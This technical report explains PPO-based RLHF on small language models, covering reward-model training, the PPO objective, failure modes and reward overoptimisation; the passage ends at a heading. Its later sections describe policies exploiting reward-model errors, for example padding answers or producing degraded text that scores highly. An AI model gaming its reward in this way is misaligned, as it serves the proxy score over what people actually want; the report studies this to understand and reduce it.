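# Why PPO-based RLHF is hard to stabilise on small language models

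## How PPO-based RLHF works and what counts as a small model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a language model, and OpenAI later used a variant of it for ChatGPT.

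PPO has a reputation for being unstable. On models of a few billion parameters or fewer, runs often drift away from sensible text, exploit errors in the reward score, or fail outright. Many people who train such models believe these problems get worse as the model gets smaller, but the evidence is mixed. Each part of a run can fail in its own way, so it helps to understand the whole training loop before asking how model size affects stability.

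### From demonstrations to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The early LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so they have 32,000 possible actions at every step.

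Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an OpenAI summarisation experiment on Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on about 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The SFT model can already do the task, though imperfectly. The policy starts as a copy of this model, and a second copy, the reference policy, is kept frozen as a record of that starting point.

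Next comes the reward model. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model is usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and it has to turn those choices into scores. For this RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

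Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one and *r* the score. Equal scores imply a coin toss, a gap of one point implies a 73% preference, and a gap of three points implies 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If a reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with their labellers' demonstrations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.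 The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of text unlike anything in the comparisons, which leads to many of the later problems.

### What PPO maximises

One could now train the policy simply to raise its score. Ziegler and colleagues warn that doing so without constraint, even on a simple reward for positive sentiment, would end in incoherent text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

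$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The difference between the two logarithms is the log-ratio. Its average is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat, and choosing it is a separate problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score on.

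*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how implementations spread the penalty over the answer's tokens. From each token's reward, they subtract β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. They add the reward model's score only at the last token. Huang and colleagues take the score only at the end-of-text token and assign a fixed score of −1 to any answer without one.

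### The update

Each round starts with the policy generating a batch of answers (512 in the runs of Huang and colleagues), which the reward model then scores. An answer of fifty tokens gets only one score, which makes it hard for the algorithm to determine which tokens contributed to it.

That is the job of the value model, also called the critic, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. Comparing successive predictions gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better a sampled token turned out than the value model had predicted. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Without discounting of later rewards, which language-model work normally leaves out, it comes down to two short formulas:

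$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

*R_t* is the reward at token *t* (the KL penalty, plus the score if the token is the last), *V_t* is the value model's prediction just before that token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each token's advantage uses only the next prediction to estimate later rewards, so the estimates are steady but include the value model's errors. At λ = 1, the advantage is the total reward that followed minus the prediction, which is right on average but noisy. λ is commonly set to 0.95.

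The policy then takes gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several steps on the same batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. The importance ratio ρ corrects for this. It is the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO clips the ratio, so the quantity to maximise is

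$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

with ε typically 0.2; the PPO loss is the same expression with a minus sign. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, the objective goes flat and the token stops pushing. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the gradient alive, so the policy can still correct itself. A separate squared-error loss trains the value model on the same batch.

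Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch. Because that version changes with every new batch, many small updates can still add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the model from the start of training. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never acts and the KL penalty provides nearly all the restraint.

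### One answer, worked through

Suppose the policy summarises a post as "Lost my keys" and stops. The reward model scores the summary 2.00, β is 0.05 and λ is 0.95. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, reference | Log-ratio | Reward | Value before token | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.020 | 1.20 | 0.180 | 0.640 |
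| my | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.40 | −0.100 | 0.484 |
| keys | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 | −0.080 | 1.30 | 0.420 | 0.615 |
| (end) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 2.005 | 1.80 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The policy is five times as likely as the reference policy to produce "keys", which incurs a penalty of 0.08. It is slightly less likely than the reference policy to end the answer here, which adds 0.005 to the score of 2 and makes the last reward 2.005. Over the whole answer, the log-probabilities under the two policies differ by 1.9 nats, and the penalty totals about 0.1, which is too small at this distance to matter much against a score of 2.

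The advantages are calculated backwards, starting with the end token's, which is 2.005 − 1.80 = 0.205. The advantage for "keys" is 0.420 + 0.95 × 0.205 = 0.615, and so on up the column. All four are positive, so the update makes the whole answer more likely. If the first gradient step raises the probability of "keys" from 0.50 to 0.62, its importance ratio is 1.24. This exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the remaining steps on this batch.

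The example also shows how much the update depends on the value model. If the model had predicted 2.30 instead of 1.30 just before "keys", the advantage of "keys" would fall from 0.615 to −0.385, and the update would discourage the most informative word in the summary. Over a very large number of samples, this kind of error mostly cancels, because it shifts the advantage of every possible next token at that position by the same amount. A small share (here 0.05, added to the advantage of "my") does not cancel and biases the update. In a batch of a few hundred answers, both parts can be large enough to matter.

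### Four networks, often one backbone

The loop thus needs four networks. The policy and the value model change throughout the run, while the reference policy and the reward model stay fixed. All four usually derive from one pretrained network. Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both start the reward model from the SFT model and the value model from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model's parameters separate from the policy's, because early updates to the value model could otherwise partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

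The policy, reward model, value model and reference policy all derive from the same backbone, so a weak backbone makes all of them worse. The policy starts out less capable, and the reward model misjudges more answers (Huang and colleagues measured lower accuracy at 1 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion). The value model is initialised from that reward model and has the harder task of judging unfinished answers. The reference policy also produces poorer text, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it.

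Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all of them, partly to save computation and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable. Their smallest policy therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. Claims about size need to specify which model is small, because a run labelled "1B" may have a small policy, a small reward model, or both.

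### What "small" means, and why people train small models

There is no agreed cut-off for a "small" language model, and the meaning of the term has changed over time. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was a big model in 2019. In this report, a small model has about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a very small one has fewer than 500 million.

The most obvious reason to use small models is that they need less hardware. PPO keeps up to four networks in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 8 gigabytes for four copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and 56 gigabytes for four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The two networks being trained also need memory for gradients and optimiser state. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs, and at 6.9 billion parameters they still had to move the reference policy and the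 reward model off the GPUs. Small models also need less hardware after training. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model fits in half a gigabyte, so a phone or a hospital's own server can hold it, and no text has to be sent to an outside server.

Limited research budgets also favour small models. Comparing two algorithms fairly takes many runs with different random seeds and settings, and few university groups can afford that at large scale. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, tests an alternative to PPO with reward models built on Pythia-1B and GPT2-large, and Lambert's exercises for readers train a model of 1.7 billion parameters. PPO can also work well on a small model, at least when experts run it with carefully collected data. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model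 to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only supervised training.

### Three ways for a run to fail

People often use "didn't work" and "collapsed" to describe quite different outcomes of a training run. Telling these outcomes apart requires two measures of quality. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The gold reward is a better measure used only for checking, such as scores from human raters, a strong judge model or a larger reward model.

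| | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | Keeps rising | Keeps growing | Ratings improve, then fall |
| Collapse | Drops suddenly and stays down | Usually jumps | Rejects nearly everything; text is often garbled or repetitive |
| Nothing learned | Flat, apart from noise | Stays near zero | Cannot tell the answers from the SFT model's |

Overoptimisation is especially deceptive because the training curves look like success. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At their β of 0.05, the KL penalty took more than 4 points off the second run's reward. Both runs still earned a higher total reward than the others, so choosing checkpoints by reward alone would have kept them. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time.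 The policy had started running words together without spaces, which someone who read only the samples might have mistaken for collapse.

In a true collapse, the reward falls too. The classic cause is an update so large that the policy starts producing bad text and cannot recover, because it then has only that text to learn from. In Schulman and colleagues' original PPO experiments, removing both the clipping and the KL penalty left one simulated robot performing worse than it had with random initial behaviour. Robots are a loose guide to language models, but the same mechanism applies to both.

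A run that learns nothing is easier to miss because nothing visibly breaks. The learning rate may be too low, β may be so high that the KL penalty outweighs any gain in reward, or the advantages may be mostly noise. The KL curve helps to separate these causes. If it stays near zero, the policy is barely changing. If it climbs while the reward stays flat, the policy is changing without improving, and noisy advantages are the more likely cause. Identifying the problem matters because raising β is a sensible response to overoptimisation but makes a stuck run even less likely to move.

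## What small reward models get wrong

Overoptimisation begins with errors in the reward model, so it matters what kinds of error a small one makes. Accuracy, calibration and usefulness are easy to confuse, but a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy, the only one of the three that most benchmarks measure, is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as people do. Calibration is how closely the preference probabilities implied by its scores match the rates at which people prefer the answers. Usefulness is how much a policy improves, measured by the gold reward, after training against the reward model.

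### What a score gap implies

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability, and it also works backwards. If people choose one kind of answer over another with probability *p*, the matching gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a reward model scores detailed answers three points higher than brief ones, which implies that people choose the detailed answer 95% of the time. If they actually choose it 70% of the time, the right gap is 0.85 points and the model is overconfident. Its accuracy on these pairs is still 70%, but its average training loss is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives every answer the same score. The right gap would give a loss of 0.61.

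PPO responds to the size of a reward gap as well as its sign. The policy gets three points for switching to detailed answers when it should get 0.85, so the switch remains worthwhile at up to about 3.5 times the KL penalty. If every gap were too large by the same factor, a larger β would fix this. Uneven errors are worse. If the same reward model scores correct answers one point above incorrect ones, and people choose the correct answer 73% of the time, that gap is accurate. People then care slightly more about correctness than about detail, but the policy gets three times as much reward for detail, so it learns to pad its answers. An accuracy test would miss this because the reward model ranks both kinds of pair correctly.

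### Accuracy at three sizes

Huang and colleagues trained reward models at all three of their Pythia sizes, with four random seeds per size. They trained each model for one pass over 92,858 human comparisons of summaries. The table gives averages over the seeds.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation pairs | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Labeller's rating 1 | 69.3% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
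| Labeller's rating 4 | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Labeller's rating 6 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| Labeller's rating 9 | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Batch 11 of the labels | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Batch 13 of the labels | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| News articles (not in the training data) | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

A gain of six points of accuracy from nearly seven times the parameters looks modest. None of the models comes close to 100%, but people don't agree with each other that often either. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's paid labellers on only about 63% of pairs (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). However, they were judging open-ended conversation, which is harder to judge than a summary.

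The extra parameters seem to help mainly on pairs where people clearly preferred one summary. The rating scale has no 5, and accuracy is lowest on either side of the missing number. Most likely, 1 means a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other, with the close calls in between. If so, the 6.9B models beat the 1B models by 10 and 7 points on the clear pairs, but by only 1 or 2 points on the close calls, where no size does much better than guessing. Huang and colleagues instead read the ratings as confidence, from low to high, and find the high accuracy at a rating of 1 odd.

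So the small reward models lose most of their accuracy on the easy cases, where one summary is clearly worse. This is a problem for PPO because scoring the worse summary higher pushes the policy towards writing more like it. Errors on close calls do little harm, since people hardly mind which summary they get.

The small models' accuracy also varies more between batches of labels. The 1B models did no better than chance on one batch but outperformed both larger sizes on another. The batches have little documentation, so it is hard to know why. The validation set is deliberately varied, comparing summaries from 241 different pairings of sources, against 47 in the training set. An average over the whole set can hide kinds of summaries about which a reward model has learned nothing, and a policy may well end up producing such summaries during training.

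The GPT-3.5 figures are harder to interpret. The 1B models agree with GPT-3.5 on 40% of pairs, while random guessing would give 50%, so the gap points to a systematic difference and not just noise. Yet the same models agree with the human labellers on 63% of pairs. If the GPT-3.5 figures all come from the same pairs, the 1B and 2.8B models must disagree with each other on about a third of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1B models learned a different set of preferences, but don't identify those preferences.

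Part of the gap between the sizes may come from the set-up. All the models used the same learning rate, which was not tuned for each size and may have suited some sizes better than others.

### Calibration depends on the data

Huang and colleagues checked calibration using a type of plot from Bai and colleagues. It shows accuracy against the score gap, alongside the curve that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The reward model is overconfident if its measured accuracy lies below the curve and underconfident if it lies above.

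Accuracy rose with the score gap, so a large gap is informative. But the match was imperfect, and Huang and colleagues call their reward models "under-calibrated", which they attribute to the variety of the validation set. The spread of the scores suggests overconfidence more than underconfidence. A calibrated model that is right 63% of the time should mostly produce gaps of around half a point, but the 1B models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.36 for the more accurate 2.8B models. This is weak evidence, because some of that spread comes from differences between posts, which cancel when two summaries of the same post are compared.

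Bai and colleagues got better results. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on conversations with an assistant. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

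The two studies' results probably differ more because of the test data than because of model size. Bai and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs, whereas many of the pairings in the summarisation test were new. A reward model with low accuracy can still be perfectly calibrated if the gaps between its scores are small enough to reflect how poorly it distinguishes between responses.

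Good calibration at the start of a run may not last, because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, where comparisons are scarce. Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Their final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the answers came from the assistant before RLHF, but only 67% when they came from RLHF-trained versions. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, but the reward signal still becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

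### Whether a larger reward model trains a better policy

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tested the effect of reward-model size by keeping a 7B policy fixed and changing only the reward model, which had 7, 14, 32 or 72 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

On RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, the four models scored between 92.0 and 95.2, with larger models scoring higher. The policies trained with them differed more than you would expect from these scores. Wang and colleagues tested the policies on ArenaHard, in which a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests, with and without a correction for style, including length. The 72B reward model produced the best policy after the correction, and its answers stayed far more stable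 in length. The answers of the policy trained with the 7B reward model kept getting longer, and much of its apparent gain disappeared after the correction.

Runs against the 7B reward model tended to collapse, and various stabilising techniques together extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The last 400 of those steps came from reward shaping alone, which squeezes the scores into a range from −1 to 1. Adding it raised the raw ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the gain from longer training was mostly in style. Runs against the 72B model needed no such techniques, but the policy in that comparison was a different 8B model, so the reward model may not be the only reason they were stable.

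Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used PPO itself in *Does RLHF Scale?* and got more mixed results. They trained a 9B policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. With four sampled answers per prompt, replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one raised the policy's score from 51.4 to 53.5 on MATH (competition problems) and from 30.1 to 32.6 on GPQA (science questions). On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the score fell from 71.0 to 70.4, and with sixteen answers per prompt the drop was larger, from 71.1 to 69.4. On AlignBench, the closest of these benchmarks to a measure of general human preference, the policy trained against the smaller reward model did clearly better.

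Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the noise in the preference labels. Another difference between the tasks may matter. For mathematics and code, the reward models also learned from labels marking solutions as right or wrong, and extra capacity probably helps a model check a solution. Human preference labels are noisier, so there may be less for a larger model to learn from them.

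The two studies disagree about whether larger reward models do better on the tasks for which people most want RLHF. Wang and colleagues' evidence that size helps is stronger, because they tested four sizes and corrected for style. Neither study includes a reward model below 7 billion parameters. If a 7B model rewards length too much, a 1B model trained on the same data probably would too, but that is an extrapolation.

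### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, though the gaps strongly affect learning. For example, two reward models could rank a policy's four most likely answers in the same order, with one scoring them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the other 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. They would be equally accurate, but the second would give the policy almost no signal to change.

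Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers that the policy itself would write to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two sampled answers. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the second model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the lower bound on training time is about 22 times higher. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, and real training has neither, so the paper also includes experiments.

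Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so the reward models were first put on a common scale. Many PPO implementations do something similar when they rescale the advantages in each batch. Rescaling corrects scores that are too small on every prompt, but it can't help when the reward model separates the answers to some prompts well and gives every likely answer to others nearly the same score.

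The experiments used Pythia policies of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, a stronger reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward, and RLOO, another relative of PPO without a value model. One of the reward models copied the gold reward but shrank the scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, so it still ranked every pair of responses correctly. The 2.8B policy improved more slowly with this reward model than with ones that misranked a third or more of the policy's own pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on some of those inaccurate reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The advantage is temporary, because a policy trained for long enough against an inaccurate score stops improving and may get worse.

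High variance is not enough either. After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward for the 2.8B policy, but 0.41 for the 1B policy. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94 for the 2.8B policy and 0.89 for the 1B policy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, so the exact values mean little, but both properties clearly matter.

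A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers it is tested on. In the 1B experiments, a reward model trained only on other language models' answers ranked 75% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 55% of pairs written by the 1B policy. Training only on the policy's answers raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 66% and lowered it on the other models' pairs to 55%. Choosing between the two reward models with a benchmark of other models' answers would therefore have selected the one that was worse at ranking the policy's answers.

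Razin and colleagues then took several small policies that had all had supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and trained them against four publicly available reward models. The table shows how much the gold reward rose on the common scale, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Size | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.272 |
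| GRM-Gemma-2 | 2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.248 |
| RM-Tulu-V2 | 8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.131 | 0.248 |
| RM-Gemma | 2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.094 | 0.243 |

This is the most direct evidence on small policies, and reward model size explains little of the results. For Pythia-1B, one 2B reward model did about as well as the 8B model, and the other 2B model did worst. The 8B model was the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B despite its mediocre benchmark score. RM-Gemma shows the danger of high variance without accuracy. It had the highest variance of the four reward models for every policy and raised proxy reward the most, but it raised gold reward the least. The reward model with the low benchmark score was a bad choice throughout, but the benchmark was little help in choosing among the other three.

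Work on larger models suggests the same. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder version of the benchmark, six related 8B reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the new test, but the policies trained on them with PPO finished within a point of each other. Wang and colleagues add that, in their experience, reward models with low benchmark scores usually produced poor policies, so accuracy is better for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

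Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, arguing that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They ran PPO on three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, for a question-answering task. They used reward models from different stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for the factual correctness models, and the ranges for relevance and completeness were similar or wider. The best policies came from reward models in the middle of each range.

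The evidence for a real paradox is weak. The judges in this experiment were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, so they were hardly more reliable than the best models under test. Picking the best policy from a large grid of runs also favours lucky runs. Reward variance could explain part of the result, since the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones. For factual correctness, though, the best reward models gave less variable scores. The experiment also doesn't show anything about small reward models as such, because Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training and kept the size fixed.

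### Small reward models since 2025

Much of the evidence on 1B reward models comes from old backbones and fairly small datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed how much improving the data can help. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million, about 280 times as many as in the summarisation experiment. People checked a small part, and language models used those judgements as examples when labelling more. A reward model trained on the result then helped to filter the rest. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for training.

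| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 70.9 | 74.4 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 75.2 | 78.7 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 79.3 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B (2024) | 71.2 | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1, 70B (2024) | 73.8 | 75.4 | 76.5 |

The 0.6B reward model roughly matches a 27B model from the year before, and the 1.7B model beats a 70B one on average. RM-Bench tests, among other things, whether style biases a reward model's scores, and the 0.6B model comes within a point of the 70B model on that benchmark. This suggests that a bias toward long, polished answers depends heavily on the training data and is not an inevitable result of small size.

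Even smaller reward models can work in narrow areas. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes 400-million-parameter reward models that rival models more than 175 times their size on reasoning and safety comparisons. They are weaker on ordinary conversation, which is what RLHF most often trains for.

The older absolute numbers are therefore out of date, but larger models still score higher. Within the new family, the average rises by more than eight points from 0.6B to 8B. The small models fall furthest behind on *RewardBench 2*, which includes choices between very similar answers. This weakness matters in PPO because a policy's answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other.

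A team with a 1B policy can now download a good 1.7B reward model instead of training a poor one, but this may not work as well as the benchmarks suggest. In *RewardBench 2*'s experiments, reward models that came from a different base model than the policy, or were trained on different prompts, kept their high benchmark scores and did well at picking the best of several finished answers. But they lagged behind other reward models when PPO trained a policy against them.

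## How optimising a flawed reward model makes outputs worse

PPO searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so PPO finds overrated answers far more often than it would by chance. This makes the reward model's errors more harmful than if PPO came across them at random, when they would do little harm. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. In RLHF, selecting answers whose scores are inflated by noise wastes part of the optimisation, and moving away from the reward model's training data can undo the gains altogether.

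### Selection on noise

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team will probably beat one picked at random. But the tallest candidates will, on average, be less able than their height suggests.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect in a simple case. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy reward *s*, the average gold reward is

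$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, an answer scoring 4 has an average gold reward of 2, and an answer scoring 6 has an average of 3. On average, half of any gain in score is illusory, but a higher score still means a better answer. Such noise can't make the outputs worse by itself. A constant error does even less harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

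Whether optimising a flawed reward model makes outputs worse depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are independent of quality and large ones are rare enough, stronger optimisation can keep raising quality. If large errors are common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), nearly all of the very highest scores come from huge errors, and the answers that receive them are no better on average than answers picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that in a similar model, quality among the top-scoring cases falls as the score rises if the tails are heavy enough.

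Actual reward models seem to have mild tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. This is weak evidence, because random tokens look nothing like a policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice probably depend on the quality of the answer. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes its biggest errors on padded answers, which are also worse.

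### Moving away from the training data

A reward model with no noise can still make a policy worse. For example, suppose the quality of a summary of *L* words is *L* − *L*²/100, so that readers prefer longer summaries up to 50 words, and quality falls after that. The summaries in the preference data all have between 10 and 40 words. In that range longer is always better, and the best straight-line fit adds about half a point per word. A reward model that learns this line ranks every pair in its data correctly.

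PPO now lengthens the policy's summaries. Quality rises from 18.75 at 25 words to 25 at 50 words, then falls to 18.75 at 75 words and zero at 100, while the proxy reward rises by half a point with every added word. Optimisation helps at first because the policy is still writing the kind of text that the comparisons covered, where the learned pattern holds, but it does harm once the policy leaves that range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which an imperfect proxy can produce this rise and fall, but also steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

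More data of the same kind would not help in the example, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) generalise the argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training finds the reward-model parameters that best fit answers from the SFT model. Once the policy has changed, other parameters would usually fit its answers better, unless the reward model is flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere. So even unlimited comparisons of SFT answers can lead to the wrong policy. This presumably affects small reward models more, since a smaller network can represent fewer patterns. Ackermann and colleagues ran PPO on a toy problem with a reward network of four hidden units. The true reward rose and then fell as the network's accuracy on the policy's own samples dropped.

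Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the same thing in small language models. They used Dr.GRPO, another relative of PPO without a value model, to train a Pythia-1B policy to summarise Reddit posts. The proxy reward model was the same size as the policy, and an 8B reward model served as the gold standard. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%, which is chance. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. At 50% accuracy, the reward model can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones, and most changes to a decent summary make it worse.

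Ono and colleagues also found that a 1B reward model lost accuracy sooner than a 2.8B one. On a chatbot task, a 1.5B policy's win rate against the reference answers fell from 37.8% before training to 26.9% afterwards.

The same thing happens with PPO and human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL coefficients and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written references. The summaries improved with light optimisation, then got worse as optimisation increased, until the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model's scores could not have caused this, because a higher score would still mean a better summary on average.

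The problem can also occur without a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score from written grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### A law for the rise and fall

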